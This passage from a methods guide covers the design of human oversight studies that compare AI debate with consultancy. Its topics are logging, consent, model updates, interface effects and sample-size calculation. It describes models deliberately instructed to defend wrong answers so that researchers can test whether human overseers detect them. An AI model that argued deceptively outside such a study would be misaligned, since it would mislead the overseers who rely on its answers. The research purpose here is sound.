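The second row covers two events. The context of quotation 1 probably changed the overseer's mind, since it includes the line showing that the captain's claim was a lie, but the second reply might have contributed. An extra judgment at 2:50 would have separated their effects. But asking for a judgment after every event would interrupt the overseer constantly, so the designer should ask for one before and one after the event that the study is about.

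### What a log can't show

Researchers often want to know what the overseer was thinking, which a log of on-screen events doesn't record. In the example, 42 seconds passed between the 80% judgment and the question to the consultant. The overseer may have been weighing the argument, rereading the quotation, typing slowly or answering the phone.

Keystroke data can narrow down what a participant was doing but can't establish it. Zhu and colleagues warn that people differ greatly in how fast they type and how they correct mistakes, so keystrokes alone may be an unreliable sign of effort. Comparing each person's pauses with their own pauses on other questions removes some of this variation, but it still can't distinguish hard thinking from distraction.

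An overseer may open a source without reading it. This seems to have happened with quotation 2, because the page was hidden for most of the time that the quotation was open. Even when the page is visible, the overseer may be looking elsewhere. The website counts from the New York University pilots with computer code have the same weakness, because a visit to a page doesn't show that the overseer learned anything from it. The answer to a short question about the passage, asked after the final judgment, would be better evidence of reading, although people can read something and forget it. An overseer who never opens the context, on the other hand, may have seen everything they needed in the quotation.

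Deleted text is ambiguous as well. An overseer who deletes half a question may have found the answer, thought of a better question or made a typing error. A change in probability just after someone opens a source doesn't prove that the source caused it. To find out whether a source helps, researchers have to choose at random which overseers get it.

Qian and colleagues mention participants who paste in answers written by a language model. This could ruin an oversight study, because a second AI closes the gap in knowledge that the study depends on. A long message entered without keystrokes is a reason to look more closely, but the overseer may have dictated it or drafted it in another program. The designer should decide before the study which patterns lead to exclusion, and apply the rule without checking whether the person's judgment was correct.

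### Consent and personal data

Bermudez Schettino and colleagues offer sample wording for a consent form. Participants learn from it that they will chat with an AI, that its answers may be wrong, which company will receive their messages and how long each party will keep them. They are also asked not to enter names or other identifying details and told that they can withdraw.

An oversight study should tell participants that the model may have instructions to argue for a wrong answer. Overseers can know this without knowing which side the model has in their session, and in the debate studies they were meant to know it. If a study hides the use of AI or deceives participants in some other way, the researchers need explicit approval from their ethics committee.

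The form should also mention keystroke capture. Software that saves each keystroke keeps text that people delete before sending and usually assume is gone, including anything private they typed by mistake. Most oversight studies can save the number of deletions and the length of pauses instead of the text itself. If a study needs the deleted words, the form should state plainly that the software records text people never send. Detailed typing patterns can also help identify a person, so researchers should think carefully before publishing them.

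Replacing names with codes reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because a participant code from a recruitment site can still identify a person. Under European data protection law, such data remain personal data. The file that links codes to people should be kept separate from the logs, and only a few people should be able to open it. Web addresses should not contain names or email addresses, since Simple Chat saves everything in the address and includes it in its exports.

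Deleting participants' data takes more planning than obtaining consent. Simple Chat doesn't delete conversations automatically, and its control panel has no delete button, so someone has to remove records directly from the database. Copies of a message may also exist in the server's log, in backups and with the model provider. The public version of Deliberate Lab, by contrast, deletes experiment data after six months, so researchers have to export everything before then. A pilot should include a practice withdrawal, in which the team tries to find and delete every record of one test participant.

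Researchers who publish their logs should first search the free text for personal details, because participants may not have followed the instruction to leave these out.

### When the model or the connection fails

Companies sometimes update a model without changing the name that researchers use to call it. Suppose a study uses one interface in the first week and another in the second, and an update between them makes the model's quotations more accurate. If the second interface scores five points higher, researchers can't tell from the data whether the interface or the update caused the increase.

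Running all conditions during the same period protects comparisons between them from model updates, because an update then affects all conditions about equally. Many providers also offer model versions with a date in the name, which are less likely to change, and the log should include any version name the provider returns with each reply. The team can also send the model the same test questions every day. Replies vary even without an update, so a change in one reply means little, but a sudden change in the average length of replies or in how often the model concedes suggests an update. Using finished transcripts avoids the problem, since the researchers generate all the text before the first session.

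Good records don't guarantee that another lab can repeat a study. Ju and Aral point out that a replication may need the same version of a commercial model, which the provider may no longer offer. If that version is gone, the saved transcripts are the only way to show new overseers what the original ones saw.

The software should wait for the model's complete reply before showing any of it. If a lost connection cuts off a reply and the software asks the model again, the second reply may differ from the first. An overseer who saw both could notice a contradiction and decide that the consultant is lying, when the model had only produced two versions of an argument. In Bermudez Schettino and colleagues' tests, the first text appeared after a median of 0.6 to 2.0 seconds when the software displayed replies as the model wrote them, and after 1.3 to 3.1 seconds when it waited for the whole reply.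 Most overseers would barely notice the extra delay. The slowest replies took up to about 20 seconds, so the screen should show that the software is still working.

The overseer's connection can also fail. The software should save each judgment as soon as the overseer submits it and let them resume from the same point. If the browser sends the final judgment twice, the server can use the request identifier to discard the duplicate. The designer should set a rule in advance for interrupted sessions, such as counting a session if the overseer returns within ten minutes.

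Simple Chat lets researchers limit costs by capping the number of turns or the amount of text a model processes, and it closes the chat once someone reaches the cap. These caps are off by default, so strangers could run up costs if the chat's address leaks. But a cap that is too low will cut off the overseers who ask the most questions, so it should be higher than the longest conversation in the pilot.

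People who leave early can distort the results even if the software works perfectly. Suppose 100 overseers start a difficult consultancy and 70 of them would judge correctly. If 20 leave, and 15 of those would have been wrong, the remaining group scores 65 out of 80, or 81%. The interface then appears to improve accuracy by 11 points because most of the people who left would have judged wrongly. The write-up should report how many people started and finished in each condition, with separate counts for sessions in which the model defended the right answer and the wrong answer.

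## Testing whether the interface changes the result

Researchers have to run the same comparison in at least two interfaces to find out whether debate would still beat consultancy if the interface changed. Even good records can't show this, because they only cover what happened in the sessions that were run.

### Shifts, changed gaps and reversals

In Michael and colleagues' study with human debaters, overseers reached 84% accuracy with debate and 74% with consultancy. A second interface could change these scores.

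| | Debate | Consultancy | Debate's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| First interface | 84% | 74% | 10 |
| Second interface, if all scores shift | 79% | 69% | 10 |
| Second interface, if the gap changes | 80% | 78% | 2 |
| Second interface, if the order reverses | 74% | 80% | −6 |

A shift doesn't affect the choice of protocol, though it matters to anyone who quotes 84% as the accuracy of debate. A smaller gap may mean that the gain from debate no longer justifies running a second debater. After a reversal, a lab that chose debate because of the first study would be using the worse protocol.

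*Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (Agrawal and Mamidi, 2026) tested three AI models that score and compare writing by presenting the same texts in different ways. Changing the rating format raised or lowered the scores but often left the texts' ranking unchanged. Framing the decision as a rejection had a worse effect, lowering one model's agreement with human preferences between summaries by 23 points. The response format can also change which answer annotators prefer. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), annotators' side-by-side judgments of two responses disagreed with their separate ratings of each in 58% of 500 comparisons.

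Whether a gap has changed can depend on the scale used to measure it. In the first interface above, the odds of a correct judgment are 84 to 16 with debate and 74 to 26 with consultancy, so the odds are 1.84 times as high with debate. Suppose a clearer screen raises consultancy to 90%. If the odds are still 1.84 times as high with debate, debate reaches 94%, and its lead falls from 10 points to 4. The gap has changed in percentage points but not in odds, whereas a reversal would appear on any scale. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007), a statistical review, calls a change that disappears on another scale removable.

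A study should report its results in percentage points even if its statistical model uses odds, because percentage points are easier to use when deciding whether to rely on a protocol. Data Colada, a blog about research methods, points out that the interaction estimate in such a model can have the opposite sign to the effect on the outcome.

### Studies that rank models

Most of the evidence on ranking changes comes from studies that compare models. *Evaluating Human-Language Model Interaction* (Lee, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022) introduced HALIE, an early framework for such comparisons, and used it to test four models on five tasks in 1,015 sessions. The models were TextDavinci and TextBabbage, a large and a small version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions; Davinci, a large version without that training; and Jumbo, from another company, AI21 Labs.

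| Task | Change in ranking |
|---|---|
| Talking about a social situation | TextDavinci got the best ratings on most measures, but people were just as willing to continue talking to Davinci |
| Answering multiple-choice questions | On nutrition, TextBabbage was the worst model alone and tied for best as an assistant. On US foreign policy, Davinci was best alone and Jumbo worst, but people did better with Jumbo |
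| Solving crosswords | People rated TextBabbage second for helpfulness but solved the least with it |
| Correcting summaries | Outside raters found TextBabbage's summaries the most faithful to the source, but users edited them the most |
| Writing metaphors | People rated TextDavinci most helpful but worked fastest with Davinci, though neither difference was significant |

The evidence for the multiple-choice reversals is weaker than it looks. Each subject had only six questions, so one more right answer raised the score of a model working alone by 17 percentage points. If sessions were evenly spread, people gave about 86 assisted answers per model in each subject, and the margin of error on the difference between two models was about 15 percentage points. Across all five subjects, people scored 69% with TextDavinci and 48% to 54% with the other models. In the crossword and summary tasks,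 the ranking of the models depended on whether researchers measured what users liked, what they achieved or what outsiders thought. Researchers can avoid that problem in an oversight study by choosing one main outcome in advance, normally the accuracy of the final judgment.

Lee and colleagues used one interface per task and left the comparison of interfaces to future work. Chang, Anderson and Hofman (2025), in *ChatBench*, crossed two models with two versions of an interface. They had 650 people answer questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning with help from GPT-4o or the weaker Llama-3.1-8b. Some people could chat with the model immediately, and others had to answer alone first. GPT-4o led by 25 points without users, by 9 when users could chat immediately, and by 5 when they answered first.

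The order of the two models stayed the same, but the gap between them shrank considerably once people were involved. The gap also differed by 4 points between the two interfaces, but that could be chance. Each of the four groups gave about 1,460 answers, so the margin of error on that difference is about 5 points even if every answer was independent.

In *Mind the Gap! Static and Interactive Evaluations of Large Audio Models*, Li, Held and colleagues (2025) collected 7,500 votes from 484 people. Participants spoke a request, read text replies from two unnamed systems and chose the better one. GPT-4o did best on the static benchmarks, which use fixed test questions and no live users. But of the six systems, participants most often preferred a simple combination of the transcription program Whisper and the text model Llama 3.

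None of 20 static benchmarks ranked the six systems in the same order as users' votes did. The highest rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was 0.33. If there were no ties, a benchmark with that correlation ordered 10 of the 15 pairs of systems the same way as users and 5 the opposite way.

Live use may not be the main reason for the mismatch. Many of the benchmarks tested whether a model could recognize things like accents, emotions or a speaker's age, while half of the real requests in a sample were questions about facts. Each session also had only one request and one reply. For text models, Li and colleagues cite correlations above 0.8 between popular benchmarks and user preferences. But *Copilot Arena* (2025), which ranks models by the code suggestions programmers prefer, reports correlations of 0.1 or less with most static benchmarks.

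All of these studies evaluate models, so they are only indirect evidence about oversight protocols. None compares debate with consultancy or instructs a model to defend a wrong answer. The audio study did not measure whether people judged correctly, and only 11% of a sample of explanations from voters mentioned accuracy. These results are a good reason to test a protocol in more than one interface, but they can't show how often a change of interface would erase its lead over another protocol.

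### Crossing two interfaces with two protocols

The direct test uses four groups, one for each combination of two interfaces and two protocols. Khan and colleagues' comparison of static and interactive sessions has this structure, and debate outperformed the other protocol in both versions. The difference between debate's leads in the two versions has a margin of error of about 9 points, so the lead could have been much larger in one of them. Debate also did better in every pilot batch that included both protocols, which gives some reassurance about the ranking of the protocols. However, prompts, models and word limits changed between batches, often several at once.

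The quote panel from the story debates would make a good test case. A study could go like this:

1. For each question, generate one debate and two consultancies, one for each answer, and save the transcripts.
2. Build two screens that are identical except that one has the panel.
3. Assign people at random to one of the four combinations of screen and protocol. In the consultancy groups, show the transcript for the wrong answer half the time.
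4. Use every question equally often in all four groups.
5. Subtract consultancy's accuracy from debate's on each screen, and compare the two results.

Both screens show the same words, so the model can't cause a difference in results between them. Neither can the response field or the time limit, as long as these stay the same. If the second screen had shorter arguments as well as a panel, researchers wouldn't know which change affected the results.

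Researchers can study two display elements by comparing each with the same basic screen or by testing every combination of the two. The second design can show whether the effect of one element depends on the other. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) used it to vary the confidence and level of detail of an AI's answers. The elements should make sense in both protocols being compared, so a comparison of debate with consultancy shouldn't use a model's own verdict as an element.

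### Live conversations always differ

Researchers can't keep the model's responses the same across live sessions, because everything the overseer writes becomes part of the model's input. If one interface leads people to ask different questions than another does, they will get different answers.

Chang and colleagues show how much this can matter. They looked at questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly in all 50 attempts on its own but that users got wrong with its help. Across more than 300 such conversations, GPT-4o gave the right answer in only 36%, a wrong answer in 21% and no clear answer in 43%. In most of them, the user's first real message was not a close rewording of the question, and users often left out information the model needed.

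Researchers can use the same questions, model version, settings and instructions in every group. In a debate, they can generate the opening statements in advance and reuse them across groups. The conversations will diverge after the overseer's first message, so the measured effect of the interface will include its effect on what people ask. That is appropriate if the aim is to learn how well the interface works as a whole.

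Researchers can help explain the effect by showing new overseers the saved conversations from both interfaces in the same screen layout, after removing any comments that reveal the first overseer's preferred answer. If conversations from one interface still lead to better judgments, that interface probably produced more informative conversations. If the advantage disappears, it may have come from the original layout or from taking part in the conversation.

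### How many judgments the test needs

A common formula for comparing two accuracies, *p*₁ and *p*₂, is:

Judgments per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 is for a significance level of 5%, and the 0.84 is for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists. For 74% against 84%, this gives:

7.84 × (0.1924 + 0.1344) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 256

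The study needs about 256 independent judgments per group, or 512 in total. A study the size of Michael and colleagues', with 154 human debates and 96 human consultancies, has slightly less than a 50% chance of detecting a true 10-point difference.

Detecting a 10-point difference between two gaps takes about twice as many judgments per group, because four accuracies contribute random error instead of two. Suppose debate leads by 84% to 74% in one interface, and both protocols score 79% in the other:

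7.84 × (0.1924 + 0.1344 + 0.1659 + 0.1659) ÷ 0.10² ≈ 516

*RCode validating 2n rule* (Simonsohn, 2014) checks this doubling with simulations. The required number rises quickly if the second interface reduces debate's lead without eliminating it. In the next table, average accuracy is 79% in both interfaces.

| Debate's lead in each interface | Difference between leads | Judgments per group | Total |
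|---|---|---|---|
| 10 points, one interface only | | 256 | 512 |
| 10 and 0 | 10 | 516 | 2,064 |
| 10 and 3 | 7 | 1,053 | 4,212 |
| 10 and 5 | 5 | 2,061 | 8,244 |

The last total is about 16 times the first. *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2023) gives the same ratio for an interaction half the size of a main effect. The interaction estimate also has twice the standard error, so its ratio of effect to standard error is a quarter of the main effect's, and the sample must be 4² times as large to make up the difference.

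Few oversight studies have collected thousands of judgments under final conditions. Collecting that many is feasible with finished transcripts, but with live sessions, most labs will be able to detect only large changes in the gap.

### Repeated judgments

The numbers above assume independent judgments, as if each came from a different person answering a different question. In practice, some people are better judges than others, so a person's eleventh judgment adds less information about overseers in general than a new person's first. If each person works in only one group, a rough correction is:

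Judgments needed = independent judgments × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*]

Here *m* is the number of judgments per person, and *r* is the correlation between two judgments by the same person. With 10 judgments each and a correlation of 0.1, the multiplier is 1.9, so the group needs 486 judgments instead of 256, which takes 49 people. With 40 judgments each and the same correlation, the multiplier is 4.9, and the group needs about 1,254 judgments from 32 people. Recruiting more people is usually better than asking the same people for more judgments.

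Reusing questions causes the same problem. If a question has a misleading answer, everyone who sees it may get it wrong, and 50 wrong judgments on it are little evidence about other questions. Khan and colleagues' 953 judgments came from only 21 people and 47 questions. Michael and colleagues acknowledge that their main tests assume independent judgments even though they reused people, stories and questions.

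If each person works in all four conditions, researchers can compare people with themselves. This removes the effect of differences in overall skill, but not of differences in how much a particular screen helps each person. Practice can also carry over from one condition to the next, so the order of conditions should vary between people. The fact-checking raters, for example, responded differently to quotations after gaining experience.

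When each person answers several questions and each question goes to several people, simulation is more reliable than the simple correction. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) used simulation to study ratings of computer-generated text, allowing for differences between raters and between texts. With typical variation, a common design of three raters and 100 texts could reliably detect only large effects, of at least 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

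*How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* used a 57-person pilot to estimate how much people varied, then simulated results for 100 to 500 participants using the effects expected in the full study instead of those found in the pilot. With 300 participants, the study would detect both main effects and the interaction more than 80% of the time. But the simulation assumed that the interaction was as large as one of the main effects, and a smaller one would have required more people. A designer should simulate several interaction sizes, including the smallest that would affect the choice of protocol.

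### When to claim a reversal

Finding that two protocols rank in opposite orders in two interfaces is weak evidence that the interface reverses their ranking. If the protocols are equally good in both interfaces, chance will put them in opposite orders about half the time. Even if debate is 4 points better than the other protocol in both interfaces, a study with 250 independent judgments per group will show opposite orders about 23% of the time.

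Researchers should claim a reversal only if the study meets these conditions:

1. Debate leads in one interface and consultancy in the other, and the 95% confidence interval for each lead excludes zero.
2. The intervals allow for repeated judgments by the same people and on the same questions.
3. Both interfaces used the same questions, model version and measure of accuracy, with people assigned at random.
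4. The researchers planned the comparison before seeing the results, or confirmed it with new people and questions.

If the first condition holds, the difference between the leads is also significant, so it needs no separate test. But the condition is hard to meet. If debate really leads by 10 points in one interface and trails by 10 in the other, a study with 256 judgments per group has an 80% chance of detecting each lead but only a 64% chance (0.8 × 0.8) of detecting both. An 80% chance of detecting both requires about 337 judgments per group.

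### Reporting a result that holds in only one interface

More often, debate has a clear advantage in one interface and the other shows no significant difference. Researchers often treat this as proof that the interface matters, but debate's advantage in one interface may not be significantly different from its advantage in the other. Data Colada lists this mistake among the likely reasons why so many studies report interactions.

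Michael and colleagues' results illustrate the problem, although their study varied the debaters, not the interface. Debate had a significant 10-point lead with human debaters and a nonsignificant 2-point deficit with GPT-4. These results differ by 12 points, but the margin of error on that difference is about 16 points, even assuming all the judgments were independent. The results therefore don't establish that debate's advantage depends on who is debating.

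Suppose debate beats consultancy by 84% to 74% with the quote panel and by 80% to 78% without it. The conclusions these percentages can support depend on the number of independent judgments.

| | 250 judgments per group | 516 judgments per group |
|---|---|---|
| Debate's lead with the panel | 10 ± 7 points | 10 ± 5 points |
| Debate's lead without the panel | 2 ± 7 points | 2 ± 5 points |
| Difference between the leads | 8 ± 10 points | 8 ± 7 points |

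Researchers can conclude from the smaller study that debate won with the panel, but not that the panel was the reason. From the larger study, they can conclude that debate's lead was bigger with the panel, but not that debate is useless without it, because its lead without the panel could be as large as 7 points.

The summary of the larger study could read: "Debate beat consultancy by 10 points when overseers had a quote panel. Without the panel, its lead was 2 points, with a 95% interval from −3 to 7." This is better than reporting only the average lead of 6 points, which doesn't match the result from either interface. If debate won with one interface and consultancy won with the other, the average could be close to zero even though the choice of protocol mattered in both.

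The write-up should give all four accuracies and list every interface the researchers tried, including any they dropped after a pilot. A lead in one of six interfaces is weaker evidence than a lead in the only one tested. If one interface is closer to what overseers will use in practice, the recommendation should be based on its result, even if another produced a larger lead.
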